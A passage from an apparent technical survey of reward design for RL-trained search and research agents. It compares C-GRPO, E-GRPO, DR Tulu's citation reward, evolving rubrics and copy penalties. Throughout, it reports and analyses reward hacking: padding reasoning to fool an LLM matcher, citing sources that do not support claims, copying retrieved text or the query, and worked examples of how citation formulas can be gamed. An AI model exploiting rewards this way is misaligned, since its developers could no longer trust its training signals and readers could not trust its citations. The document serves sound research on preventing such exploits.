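### Scores, ablations and costs

The table averages the published scores over four benchmarks: BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart, xbench-DeepSearch and GAIA. E-GRPO is an earlier alternative that gives partial credit for wrong answers.

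| Training | 4B, 64k tokens | 4B, 128k tokens | 30B, 64k tokens | 30B, 128k tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 22.8 | 30.3 | 29.3 | 37.6 |
| Outcome reward (GRPO) | 27.8 | 28.7 | 35.6 | 37.0 |
| E-GRPO | 28.5 | 30.5 | 33.7 | 38.4 |
| C-GRPO | 32.8 | 36.6 | 38.2 | 43.0 |

C-GRPO had the highest score on every benchmark, for both agent sizes and at both token limits. Its lead over the outcome reward was larger at 128,000 tokens than at the shorter limit, at 8.0 points compared with 5.1 for the smaller agent and 6.0 compared with 2.6 for the larger one. This also helps to rule out the possibility that the outcome-trained agents scored poorly at 128,000 tokens because any agent trained with a 64,000-token limit learns to finish early. The C-GRPO agents were trained under the same limit and still benefited from the longer one.

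DeepSeek-V3.2 was the judge in training, but the benchmarks used GPT-5-Chat, which only compared the final answer with a gold answer. The gains are therefore unlikely to come from exploiting the judge. They also carried over to DeepResearch Bench, a test of long reports, where the larger agent scored 42.0 with C-GRPO and 39.3 with the outcome reward.

Zhang and colleagues ran their ablations on the smaller agent, and the averages below are for 128,000 tokens.

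| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| C-GRPO, α = 0.3 | 36.6 |
| α = 0.1 | 30.8 |
| α = 0.5 | 32.4 |
| Without the step that names hidden entities | 34.3 |
| Without the link check | 31.9 |
| Criteria reward for wrong answers too | 27.1 |

In the last row, an agent trained this way did worse than the SFT model it started from. GRPO's normalisation can turn a little partial credit into a large advantage. Zhang and colleagues found that wrong rollouts got positive advantages whenever a group had few correct answers or many overlong ones, which was common early in training.

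When the weight α was set to 0.5, scores fell on all four benchmarks, most of all on GAIA. The researchers suspect that the criteria distracted the policy from finding the right answer.

C-GRPO makes agents slower. The number of tool calls kept rising during training, and on the parkway question the C-GRPO agent took 41 rounds while the other agent took 21. Both gave the same answer, so the 20 extra rounds would not have helped a user who wanted only the answer. Training also takes more work, because a judge has to read every response and its cited pages.

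The extra work helped on the spy question. The C-GRPO agent took 54 rounds, identified the spy as Nadezhda Ulanovskaya, traced the other people in the chain and answered "Australian". But its evidence did not fully match one condition. In the question, her husband blew his cover to a group of foreign officers in Asia, while the page the agent found describes an old acquaintance recognising him in Shanghai. The agent noted the mismatch in its reasoning but still cited the page.

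### Partial credit for wrong answers

E-GRPO and SubSearch also reward intermediate steps, and they add their bonus when the answer is wrong. They address a different weakness of outcome rewards, which give a rollout with one mistake near the end the same 0 as one that found nothing.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-grained Search Agent Supervision*, introduced E-GRPO. Programs that generate multi-step questions know which entities the path runs through but usually throw that list away. E-GRPO keeps it and looks for those names in the agent's reasoning. A correct rollout earns 1, and a wrong one earns

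$$R = \alpha \times \frac{\text{share of the entities that this rollout named}}{\text{largest share in the group}}$$

with α again at 0.3. Malformed and overlong rollouts earn 0. One example asks who directed the 1997 film starring the actor who won an Oscar for *The Revenant*. If another rollout named both Leonardo and *Titanic*, a rollout that names only Leonardo and answers "Gus Van Sant" earns 0.15.

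The entity count is related to the quality of a rollout. Correct rollouts named more of the entities than wrong ones on 1,939 questions and fewer on 487. In early runs, though, Zhao and colleagues used a language model to do the matching, and the policy learned to get credit by lengthening its reasoning with relevant-sounding phrases that contained none of the right entities. Exact string matching removed that loophole. The program also ignores names that appear only in search results, because agents often retrieved an entity and then failed to use it.

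In the E-GRPO experiments, the new reward raised the average score on the same four benchmarks from 24.4 to 26.6 for a 7-billion-parameter agent and from 32.7 to 33.6 for a 30-billion-parameter one. Zhang and colleagues found a less consistent benefit. In their runs, E-GRPO scored below the plain outcome reward for the larger agent at 64,000 tokens and slightly above it in their other settings.

The two studies also disagree about whether wrong rollouts should ever earn credit. Zhao and colleagues count it as an advantage that a group with no correct answer still produces an update, while Zhang and colleagues blame such updates for the failure of their last ablation. They may disagree partly because their rewards give credit for different things. E-GRPO requires the names on the original path, whereas the criteria reward accepts any entities that fit the criteria and link to the agent's own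 answer, even if that answer is wrong. Under the criteria reward, a wrong rollout can therefore satisfy many criteria by building a consistent case for the wrong candidate. The studies also used different models and training questions, so this explanation is only a guess.

E-GRPO agents made fewer tool calls than agents trained on the outcome reward. Zhao and colleagues present this as efficiency, but *Chaining the Evidence* treats a falling number of calls as a symptom of shortcuts. Either interpretation can be right, because the number of calls doesn't show which conditions the agent left unchecked.

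Petcu, Kanoulas and de Rijke (2026), in *SubSearch*, avoid both entity lists and judge models. Their agent splits a question into smaller queries, and an embedding model, which turns text into vectors, scores the result. The answerability score is the average similarity between a query and the top three documents it retrieves. The decomposition score is higher when the smaller queries together resemble the original question but differ from each other. Apart from a small format bonus, the reward is

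$$R = EM + \beta\,(1 - EM) \times \frac{\text{answerability} + \text{decomposition}}{2}$$

where β changes during training and is larger when the agent has recently been getting more answers wrong. The factor 1 − EM removes the bonus from correct answers. Petcu and colleagues chose this form because a plain weighted sum penalised correct rollouts whose queries scored poorly.

A 3-billion-parameter base model trained this way averaged 0.367 on exact match over seven question sets, compared with 0.312 for Search-R1. Prompting the agent to split its questions, without the new rewards, gave 0.322, so most of the gain seems to come from the rewards. But the instruction-tuned version of the same model averaged only 0.303, below the 0.336 of its Search-R1 counterpart. In the comparison of reward variants, the intermediate rewards also lowered the score on NQ, where most questions don't need splitting.

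The answerability score can reward a query that closely resembles the documents it retrieves but brings the agent no nearer to the answer. A search for a famous name would often score well this way. Petcu and colleagues don't report a policy that exploited this weakness.

The table gives the rewards for three rollouts on one question, leaving out format bonuses.

| Reward | Correct, whole chain checked | Correct by the shortcut | Wrong, most of the chain found |
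|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| E-GRPO | 1 | 1 | Up to 0.3 |
| SubSearch | 1 | 1 | Above 0 |
| C-GRPO | 1 | 0.76 | 0 |

Only C-GRPO separates the first two columns. E-GRPO and SubSearch may help a policy learn from hard questions, but neither gives an agent an incentive to check the other conditions once it has found the right answer.

### Questions without a known chain

C-GRPO works because each question was built from separate facts, and a model can split it back into them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not transfer directly to open-ended questions, where some requirements are unstated. For example, "Is this medicine safe for my father?" doesn't list the conditions someone would have to check to answer it well. C-GRPO requires less than E-GRPO in one respect, since it needs only the text of the question and not the hidden names.

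Later methods mostly require more structured training data. *STAMP* (2026) pairs every training question with a graph of its hidden entities and the facts that connect them. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) extends the approach to reports by training on queries that come with a ready-made rubric, and the rubric score makes up half of the total reward. However, according to *KnowGPO* (October 2026), most systems still train on a single right-or-wrong reward at the end of the rollout.

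The other option is to leave the reward unchanged and write questions without shortcuts. Deng and colleagues choose obscure subjects, replace exact names and dates with ranges or descriptions, and prefer facts that reveal little on their own. They then run a strong agent on each draft and revise the question if the agent solves it too easily. Counting searches isn't enough to tell whether a question is too easy. On OpenSeeker, an existing set of questions, successful rollouts averaged 50.2 retrieval calls, yet the answer had typically appeared by the second or third round. In 20% of these rollouts, the agent named the answer before any search result did.

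A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on rollouts from these questions scored 83.3 on BrowseComp, up from 62.9. The rollouts came from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much stronger model, so the absence of shortcuts can't explain the whole gain. The evidence for C-GRPO comes from much weaker agents, the best of which scored 24.8 on the same benchmark in *Chaining the Evidence*. Agents that solve most of BrowseComp may take fewer shortcuts, or they may be better at choosing which conditions to skip.

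## Citing sources that do not support the claim

The judge in C-GRPO reads all the cited pages together, but people reading a long report usually want to check one sentence, and they expect the source cited there to support it.

If a reward checks only that an answer includes citations, an irrelevant source scores as high as one that supports the claim. In the lighthouse example, the agent could name Elena Marsh and cite either a harbour record that mentions her or a page about Port Calder's fishing fleet. The agent would have to search for the record and might not find it, whereas the fishing page may already be in the transcript.

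In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) trained a preference model only on surface features of citations, so it couldn't tell whether a source supported the claim. It preferred the output of post-trained models (those fine-tuned after their initial training) 86% of the time. Holding the number of citations fixed showed that it was rewarding quantity.

### The citation reward in DR Tulu

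*DR Tulu* gives a small reward for the presence of citations through its format reward, which teaches the output syntax and gives 0.3 out of 1 for including at least one citation tag. The format reward reached its maximum early in training, and a reward that every rollout receives in full has no effect under GRPO.

A separate citation reward does depend on the sources. A program splits the answer into claims and records any snippet identifiers each one cites. A judge model then gives each claim *c* a support score *r* and a relevance score *p*.

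| Claim | Support, *r* | Relevance, *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Cites at least one snippet | 1 if the snippets fully support it, 0.5 if partially, 0 if not | 1 if the snippets are relevant, 0 if not |
| Cites nothing but needs a citation | 0 | 1 |
| Cites nothing and needs no citation | 1 | 1 |

The two scores combine into an F1 for the claim, which is 0 if both are 0:

$$F_1(c) = \frac{2\,r(c)\,p(c)}{r(c) + p(c)}$$

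The program also computes $R_{\text{id}}$, the share of distinct identifiers in the answer that match a snippet the agent actually retrieved. An answer without citations gets 0 for this part. With $\overline{F_1}$ for the average over all claims, the citation reward is

$$R_{\text{cite}} = 0.6\,\overline{F_1} + 0.4\,R_{\text{id}}$$

Two hypothetical answers show what this formula rewards. The first makes ten claims and cites a real snippet for each, but none of the snippets supports its claim. Every claim has an F1 of 0, even if its snippet is on the right topic. The answer still earns 0.4 because all its identifiers resolve.

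The second answer makes twenty claims. One has a citation that fully supports it, and the judge labels the other nineteen as needing no citation. Every claim has an F1 of 1, so the answer earns the full reward of 1. If the single citation supports its claim only partially, the reward is still 0.99.

These are calculations from the formula, and *DR Tulu* does not report a policy that learned either strategy. The first answer scores much lower than a well-cited one, but higher than the same ten claims with no citations, which score 0 if the judge decides they need sources. In a group of five otherwise equal rollouts, if four cite nothing and one adds citations that don't support its claims, that one gets an advantage of +2.

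The second answer may be good, since a report that mostly reasons from one source needs few citations. But averaging over claims also lets harmless sentences offset bad ones. If the first answer added thirty sentences that need no citation, its reward would rise from 0.4 to 0.85. The rubric reward encourages the policy to include real content, but it may not discourage filler.

Another weakness is that the judge receives all of a claim's snippets as one text. Citing more snippets makes it more likely that one supports the claim, and the irrelevant ones may not lower the relevance score. Two papers add penalties that discourage this, apparently as a precaution. *MedAgent-R1* penalises retrieval calls partly to stop a policy from citing many search results per claim. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, add a redundancy penalty against "citation hacking" (citing every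 retrieved document).

Decorative citations can be hard to spot in a finished report. *DR Tulu* includes an answer about a mutation in a calcium-channel gene, in which the agent wrote that variant catalogues emphasise the need for functional tests. The agent cited a page titled "Total 90 pathogenic variants reported for Spinocerebellar ataxia type 6". The identifier is real, and the page may make that point somewhere, but a count of variants seems an unlikely source for it.

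### Training with the citation reward switched off

Scoring every claim takes many calls to the judge. *DR Tulu* found that this slowed training dramatically, and switched the citation reward off after step 650, when the reward had converged. To test whether the reward still mattered, the paper compared two branches of a run from that step to step 1,300, one trained with the reward and one without.

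| | HealthBench | ResearchQA | SQAv2 | DeepResearchBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With citation reward | 42.7 | 71.0 | 86.4 | 42.1 | 60.6 |
| Without | 44.7 | 71.9 | 86.7 | 41.4 | 61.2 |

A difference of 0.6 is too small to show that the citation reward does harm. The developers conclude that the rubrics, not the citation reward, drive the agent's gains. That may be right for overall report quality after step 650, but both branches had trained with the citation reward until then, so the test can't show whether a policy would learn to cite well without it.

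The ablation also doesn't report separate citation scores. SQAv2, a test of questions about scientific literature, gives some indirect evidence. Its overall score matches the plain average of four parts, two of which are citation precision, which falls when citations don't support their claims, and citation recall, which falls when claims lack a supporting citation. The two branches differ by only 0.3 on SQAv2, so citation quality can't have dropped much in the branch without the reward unless better content offset the drop.

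Over a longer period, citations did get worse. In the main run, the developers switched the reward back on from step 3,350 to step 4,000 because citation performance had dropped. *DEEPRUBRIC* reports that while the reward was off, precision on SQAv2 fell from 90.6 at step 1,000 to 88.6 at step 1,900, and recall fell from 76.1 to 73.7. At that rate, a 650-step branch would be too short to reveal the decline in an overall average.

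### Extra checks in DeepRubric

*DEEPRUBRIC* adapts the same reward and gives it a weight of 0.2 in the total. It keeps the 0.6 for support and relevance but replaces $R_{\text{id}}$ with

$$R_{\text{form}} = v\,m\,(0.7 + 0.1\,d + 0.2\,n)$$

Here *v* is the share of identifiers that resolve, and *m* is the share of cited claims with at least 4 words and 18 characters. *d* measures how well the citations are spread over the answer, and *n* is the number of distinct valid citations divided by six, capped at 1.

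The length check stops a policy from wrapping a citation tag around a single word. The count lowers the reward for the answer with one good citation from 1 to about 0.9. But the answer with only unsupported claims still gets 0.4 if it has six valid identifiers spread evenly, which a policy can arrange without reading the sources. The presence and arrangement of citations account for up to 0.12 of the total reward, including a small format term for having any citation at all, and support and relevance account for another 0.12.

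Citations nevertheless improved during training. On SQAv2, *DEEPRUBRIC*'s citation precision rose from 83.9 after SFT to 91.5 after reinforcement learning, and its citation recall rose from 61.4 to 72.2. *DR Tulu*'s precision rose from 65.3 to 90.5, and its recall from 51.6 to 71.6. SQAv2 used a different judge model from the one that trained DR Tulu, so DR Tulu's gains probably did not come only from exploiting the training judge, although two judges can share a weakness. The main ablations in *DEEPRUBRIC* change the rubrics but not the reward weights, so they don't show how much of its improvement came from the citation reward.

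### How accurate are the verifiers?

Among early systems, WebGPT (2021) learned from human preferences between cited answers, and GopherCite (2022) learned from a dedicated model that scored whether a quoted passage supported a claim. Newer training methods mostly use general-purpose models to judge citations. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight such models in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*

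Researchers generated a long report with cited sources on 25 topics, from calculus to penguins, and deliberately corrupted about 60% of its cited claims. They used 19 kinds of edits, including wrong dates, reversed causes, exaggeration and links to real pages on another topic. The report contained 624 pairs of a claim and a citation. For each pair, a judge had to decide whether the source was relevant and whether it supported the claim. Six language models proposed reference labels for both questions, and a human reviewer checked all 1,248 labels and settled the 378 on which the models disagreed.

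In the table, F1 combines the share of good citations that a judge accepted with the share of its acceptances that were correct. It is a different measure from the token F1 used to score answers.

| Judge | Relative cost | F1, relevance | F1, support |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 0.851 | 0.649 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.8 | 0.823 | 0.724 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.1 | 0.908 | 0.710 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.5 | 0.888 | 0.671 |
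| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.3 | 0.746 | 0.708 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 0.819 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 0.700 | 0.726 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 0.866 | 0.750 |

More expensive judges were not reliably better. The confidence intervals of all eight judges overlap on support. Every judge was too strict on relevance, accepting between 42.9% and 72.0% of the sources when 79.3% were relevant. The prompt may be part of the reason, because it also mentions supporting information, and some judges rejected sources that were on topic but contradicted the claim.

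Models with similar F1 scores can make very different errors. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B have F1 scores of 0.671 and 0.649 on support, but GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18% of the supported claims and GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47%. Since 18.4% of the claims were actually supported, these figures imply that GPT-5.4-mini accepted about 14% of the unsupported claims and GPT-OSS-120B about 2%.

Leung and colleagues didn't train a policy with any of these judges, so the effect on training has to be inferred. A lenient judge such as GPT-5.4-mini would still favour good citations on average, since it accepted far more supported claims than unsupported ones. But it would probably miss some kinds of error more often than others. Across the eight judges, the share of edited claims rejected ranged from about 86% for the subtlest edits, such as partial truths and understatement, to nearly 100% for outright negations.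 A policy trained against such judges could learn to make claims that are nearly right, because the judges miss those errors most often.

A judge's strictness matters less if it affects all rollouts equally, because GRPO compares each rollout with the group's average. It does more harm when it lowers the reward for some kinds of sentence and not others. Under the formula in *DR Tulu*, a cited claim scores 0 if the judge wrongly rejects its source, while a sentence that needs no citation scores 1. If the judge accepts only 53% of good citations, as GPT-OSS-120B did, a specific, well-supported claim scores on average roughly half as much as a vague remark. This rewards the policy for hedging, making fewer claims that need sources, or staying so close to a source's wording that the judge is unlikely to reject the citation.

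Leung and colleagues conclude that developers should worry more about judges' strictness than about the fabrications they miss. Their results support this for the eight judges tested on this report. But the results come from a single document with errors planted in advance, whereas training would keep pushing a policy toward whatever errors its own judge misses.

One judge prompt in *DEEPRUBRIC* counts a claim as fully supported if the snippet supports most of its information. A claim that names the right drug and the right trial but gives the wrong percentage might well pass.

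### Citation errors before and after reinforcement learning

Unsupported citations are common even without a reward for citing. In the report that Leung and colleagues generated, only 18.4% of the claim-source pairs passed the support check, although about 40% of the claims were unedited. Even if every pair that passed came from an unedited claim, more than half of the unedited claims lacked support. Leung and colleagues also cite an earlier test of 14 models in which factual support fell by about 42% as agents went from 2 to 150 tool calls. A high rate of unsupported citations in a trained agent is therefore weak evidence of reward hacking unless the same model had a lower rate before training.

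| Agent | Training reward | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedAgent-R1 | Correct answer only | Claims without a supporting citation | 16.5% | 31.8% |
| MedAgent-R1 | Correct answer, if every claim has support | Same | 16.5% | 4.7% |
| Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search | Correct answer only | Citations that move to a planted phrase, on NQ | 14.0% | 12.8% to 14.7% |

*MedAgent-R1* reports the clearest increase in claims without a supporting citation. Its agent, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, writes a summary of its evidence with numbered citations before it answers. After supervised fine-tuning, 16.5% of the agent's claims had no citation or cited a search result that did not support them. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers raised the same model's accuracy from 69.6% to 74.6%, but also raised the share of such claims to 31.8%.

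The developers call this confident hallucination and attribute it to the policy answering from memory and adding a justification afterwards. The reward gave no credit for citations, so the policy was not adding them to increase its score. Part of the increase may have come from the policy losing what it learned from the SFT examples, which had been filtered for supported claims, because the later reward did nothing to preserve it. Either way, the comparison shows that reinforcement learning made the citations worse.

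The reward that reversed this, leaving out smaller terms for relevant searches and for few retrieval calls, is

$$R = r_{\text{acc}} \cdot \mathbb{1}[r_{\text{faith}} > 0] + \lambda\, r_{\text{faith}}$$

where $r_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a correct answer. A small model estimates how likely it is that each claim follows from a source it cites. If every claim passes a threshold, $r_{\text{faith}}$ is the average of these estimates. If even one claim fails, $r_{\text{faith}}$ is negative and the rollout loses its credit for the correct answer. Harmless sentences can't dilute a bad citation here, as they can in *DR Tulu*.

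A gate this strict could teach the policy to write fewer claims. If each claim fails independently 16.5% of the time, a summary of five claims passes about 41% of the time and a summary of ten only 16%. The results don't suggest that this happened to any harmful extent. Measured against claims that physicians wrote for the same questions, the agent's evidence summaries became more complete, scoring 82.6 instead of 58.7. Accuracy was 75.1%, so the gate did not reduce it.

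*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) found no such deterioration in three other agents trained on correct answers. It compared Search-R1, ReSearch and a similar agent, R-Search, with the Qwen model that all three started from. Each model answered from the same five passages and cited one after every sentence. Khan and Bhuyan then copied four words from the answer into a passage the model had not cited, and asked again. For example, the original Qwen model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. After "Heath Ledger plays the" was added to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon.

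On four question sets, the untrained model's citation moved to the planted phrase between 2.9% and 14.8% of the time. Search-R1 and ReSearch had similar rates overall, while R-Search had somewhat higher rates on all four sets. The test was large enough to detect a change of about 7 percentage points, but not one of 2 or 3. It measures how easily matching words attract a citation, not how often citations are wrong in normal use.

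The two results are compatible. The medical agent wrote citations throughout its training, so its citations could get worse as the policy changed. The agents that Khan and Bhuyan tested were trained on short answers, which gave them little occasion to cite.

Training on answers alone can even improve citations slightly. In *MCite-RL* (2026), which trains agents to retrieve material that includes images, citation precision rose a little without a citation reward and then levelled off. With a citation reward, it rose further. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that the outcome-trained agent in *Chaining the Evidence* cited fewer pages than its SFT version.

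Naboulsi looked for the same problem in models without a search tool, which usually fail by citing references that don't exist. The study tested twelve open models at different stages of training on 900 questions about court cases, science and medicine. Fabrication rose from 4.8% to 56.7% with post-training. Asking for citations also raised the fabrication rate sharply in the post-trained models but not in the base models, a difference of 47.8 points. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning citations had a smaller effect, so length alone doesn't explain the increase.

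Naboulsi had also predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most where it was most tempting, but it did not. The study's verdict on reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven", since a model that has learned to follow instructions may invent sources simply because someone asked for them. Settling the question would require changing the reward during training. For search agents, one test would be to train the same model with and without the support term in its citation reward. If the version rewarded only for valid identifiers learned to attach more of them to claims they don't support, that would be a learned exploit.

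## Copying retrieved text

Even when the reward checks whether sources support the claims that cite them, the agent can exploit it by copying text from those sources. Suppose that in the lighthouse example the harbour record includes the sentence "The board met in March to discuss the price of lamp oil". If the agent copies this sentence into its report and cites the record, a judge will find full support, although the sentence has nothing to do with who designed the lighthouse. The relevance score in *DR Tulu*'s citation reward doesn't prevent this, because it compares the snippet with the claim and not with the question. A sentence the agent writes itself could be far more useful, but it might misstate the source.

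Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, measured how much safer copying is. In a set of answers with human labels, 12.2% of the sentences that models had written themselves lacked support in the passages, compared with 1.9% of the copied ones. If the reward is the share of supported sentences and a share ρ of them is copied, then

$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

where $s_c$ and $s_a$ are the support rates of copied sentences and of the model's own. With the human labels, the expected reward rises from 0.878 for an answer with no copying to 0.981 for one that is all copied. The difference is only 0.1, but GRPO can magnify it.

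### What a support reward taught

Pham and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on this reward. The model wasn't a search agent, because it received five passages with each question instead of searching, but it could likewise copy from the passages or write its own text. The table shows results on ASQA, a set of questions that need answers of several sentences. Copy share is the percentage of an answer's words that lie in verbatim runs from the passages. A vacuous sentence is one that the question alone supports, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. The last column is an exact-match score, which for answers this long presumably counts the gold answers that appear in the text.

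| Training | Words per answer | Copy share | Refusals | Vacuous sentences | Reward | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5 | 38.8 | 6.1 | 21.5 | 87.1 | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 13.7 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 18.1 | 98.9 | 27.6 |
| GRPO with drift penalty | 60.0 | 39.2 | 14.7 | 28.5 | 92.3 | 41.8 |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 36.9 | 11.8 | 64.5 | 67.4 | 92.0 | 20.2 |

Plain GRPO produced answers of about 14 words, most of them copied. Copying alone wouldn't shorten an answer, but the reward is averaged over sentences, so the policy can also raise it by keeping only the safest sentence.

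A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model held copying at its original level, but refusals more than doubled. The copy penalty reduced copying, but the model then declined to answer 64.5% of the questions. Since the average reward was still 92.0, most of those refusals must have passed the support check. A refusal can be written without copying, so it satisfies both parts of the reward.

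Credit assignment adds to the problem because GRPO gives every sentence the advantage of the answer it belongs to. The update therefore hardly distinguishes copied sentences from those that the model wrote itself with support from the passages. Using samples from the untrained models, Pham and colleagues calculated that, among the sentences whose probability GRPO would change, it would raise the probability of 72.0% of the copied ones and 75.5% of the model's own supported ones.

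Their own method scores each sentence separately. A sentence earns credit

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{not copied}] \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{not vacuous}] \cdot \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\ln p}{\ln \kappa}\right)$$

where *p* is the checker's probability that the passages support the sentence and κ is the threshold for counting it as supported. The last factor is 0 at the threshold and 1 when the checker is certain. The method then compares each sentence's credit with that of all the sentences in the group, across answers. A copied sentence always ranks last, level with an unsupported one, however good the rest of its answer is.

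Across four models and five question sets, this method cut the share of unsupported sentences among those the models wrote themselves by a median of 38%, according to a judge not used in training. The models also wrote 46% more supported sentences of their own. Two judge models that compared whole answers rated them about equal to the untrained models' answers, so the method improved faithfulness but not overall quality. It still did better than the other training methods, none of which the judges preferred to the untrained models. In principle, a policy could still pass the copy test by changing a word every so often, because the test counts only verbatim runs of some minimum length.

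### Evolving rubrics in DR Tulu

*DR Tulu* gives the same exploit in a search agent, "copying retrieved results verbatim to maximize citation precision", as an example of reward hacking that its rubrics can catch. It doesn't report how often the policy did this. Copying probably earned less reward there than in the experiments by Pham and colleagues, because the citation reward was a small addition to the rubric reward.

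One published answer, a report on a calcium-channel gene, may show something similar. The trained agent cited a single PubMed page six times, each time for a version of the claim that a form of migraine with ataxia is associated with particular mutations. Each repetition is safe under a check of whether the cited source supports the claim. The example lists only the titles of its sources, so readers can't tell whether the agent copied the wording from the page.

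The remedy that *DR Tulu* proposes is reinforcement learning with evolving rubrics, in which the criteria for a question change as the policy changes. Before training, a program searches the web for each question and gives the results to a language model, GPT-4.1, which writes a set of criteria that stay in force throughout. At each training step, the method then does the following:

1. The policy produces a group of rollouts for the question.
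2. GPT-4.1 reads all of them, including their search results, together with the existing criteria. It writes a few new ones. Positive criteria describe strengths that the existing list misses, and negative criteria describe faults such as reward hacking.
3. A smaller judge model scores every answer on every criterion as 0, 0.5 or 1, and GRPO updates the policy.
4. The program deletes any of the added criteria on which all the rollouts scored the same. It ranks the rest by the standard deviation of their scores and keeps only those at the top, up to a fixed number.

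A negative criterion has a negative weight, and the program divides the total score by the sum of the positive weights. Suppose a question has four positive criteria of weight 1 and a criterion against copying of weight −1. A report that meets three of the four positive criteria scores 0.75, or 0.5 if the judge finds that it copies.

The selection rule suits GRPO because a criterion on which every rollout scores the same can't affect the advantages. But it also means the method can detect copying only while some rollouts copy and others don't. If every rollout in a group copies before GPT-4.1 has identified the behavior, there is no contrast for it to describe. If training eliminates copying, the criterion no longer separates the rollouts and the program deletes it, so GPT-4.1 has to identify copying again if it returns.

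GPT-4.1 is given the search results when it writes the criteria, but the judge that applies them receives only the question, the final answer and one criterion. Unless that criterion quotes the copied passage, the judge has no retrieved text to compare with the answer and has to guess from the style whether it was copied.

The evidence for negative criteria comes from an easier case. In a small experiment, the developers trained Qwen3-8B, without a search tool, repeatedly on one request to write a survey paper about retrieval-augmented generation. Two runs started with a single criterion, that the response should mention the first paper to propose the technique, but only one run could add more. Some responses unexpectedly contained Python code. The added criteria penalised it, and code became less common than in the run with the fixed criterion. This shows that the method can respond to a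 fault nobody anticipated. But code is easy to see in an answer, and the comparison run was easy to beat because a single criterion penalises almost no faults.

The developers also compared fixed and evolving criteria in full training runs of 650 steps with search. The average score over four benchmarks was 57.3 with fixed criteria and 58.2 with evolving criteria. The largest gain was 1.7 points, on SQAv2, and the score on HealthBench fell by 0.4. These benchmarks measure overall quality, so a drop in copying could accompany either a higher or a lower score. For instance, SQAv2 includes citation precision, which copying would raise. Counting verbatim passages in the reports from both training runs would have directly tested whether evolving criteria reduce copying.

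### Copying the user's query

A policy can also copy its input instead of the search results. In *SAGE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to rewrite users' queries before they go to a search engine. The reward was NDCG@10, which scores the first ten results and gives more credit for relevant documents near the top. When they reproduced earlier methods, the models tended to return the query unchanged.

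The original queries scored 0.663 on HotpotQA, while the untrained model's rewrites averaged 0.637. Copying the query was therefore usually better than rewriting it, so the update reinforced copying. Wang and colleagues say this is partly because many search models have trained on these same benchmarks and perform worse when the wording changes slightly. On NFCorpus, a medical dataset, an earlier method called DeepRetrieval scored 0.3676 after training, against 0.3677 for the original queries, which is what a policy that copies nearly everything would score.

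Copying the query unchanged is reward hacking only in a loose sense. The reward measures what the designers want, which is finding the right documents, and reusing a good query is a sensible way to find them. But the policy stops searching for better queries, and once every rollout in a group copies the query, the group provides no learning signal.

An earlier prompt told the model to keep the query if it couldn't find a better one. Wang and colleagues tried replacing it with a prompt that encourages rewriting. They also tried subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for an exact copy. The table gives the results on HotpotQA.

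| Condition | NDCG@10 | Share of queries changed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that allows keeping the query | 0.671 | 50.9% |
| Prompt that encourages rewriting | 0.694 | 95.1% |
| Same, with a penalty of 0.02 for copying | 0.692 | 99.8% |

The new prompt accounted for nearly all of the reduction in copying. GRPO may explain why, since a penalty that applies to every rollout in a group cancels out, whereas a prompt can make the rollouts differ from the start. With the new prompt, the penalty removed almost all the remaining copies but slightly lowered the score. Some of those copies were probably the best available queries. If the original query scores 0.66 and the best rewrite scores 0.65, a penalty of 0.02 for copying gives the worse query the higher reward. The penalty also applies only to identical text, so a policy could avoid it by adding a word that makes no difference.

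*QREF* (2026) instead rewards refined queries for retrieving more of the evidence than the agent's original queries did. A copied query retrieves nothing extra, so it earns no reward, but it isn't penalized for being unchanged. A separate penalty applies to rewrites so degenerate that the search returns empty or malformed results. If the training algorithm compares rollouts within a group, however, a copy will still rank above a rewrite that makes the results worse.

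### Copying passages into an evidence field

Some agents write down the useful parts of each search result before they continue. In Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Search and Refine During Think*, the agent, called AutoRefine, does this in a "refine" block after every search, and part of its reward depends on what the blocks contain:

$$R = \begin{cases} F_1 & \text{if } F_1 > 0 \\ 0.1 & \text{if } F_1 = 0 \text{ and the blocks contain every word of the gold answer} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

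Here $F_1$ is the token F1 of the final answer. SIGHT's 0.2 bonus for extracted evidence, described earlier, depends on nearly the same condition.

The formula has no term for length, so an agent that copies all three retrieved passages into the block meets the condition whenever the search has returned the gold answer. The answer's words don't have to occur together. For the lighthouse question, a passage about a painter named Elena and another about a salt marsh would be enough.

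Only rollouts whose final answer scores zero can get the bonus, so it goes to a policy that retrieved the right answer but failed to identify it. Such a policy can't reliably select the relevant sentence, so copying everything is the safest way to get the bonus. The incentive is strong on hard questions. If all five answers in a group are wrong and only one rollout has copied the passages that contain the gold answer, that rollout gets an advantage of +2. If another rollout answers correctly, the copying rollout's advantage is about −0.3, so the incentive mostly disappears.

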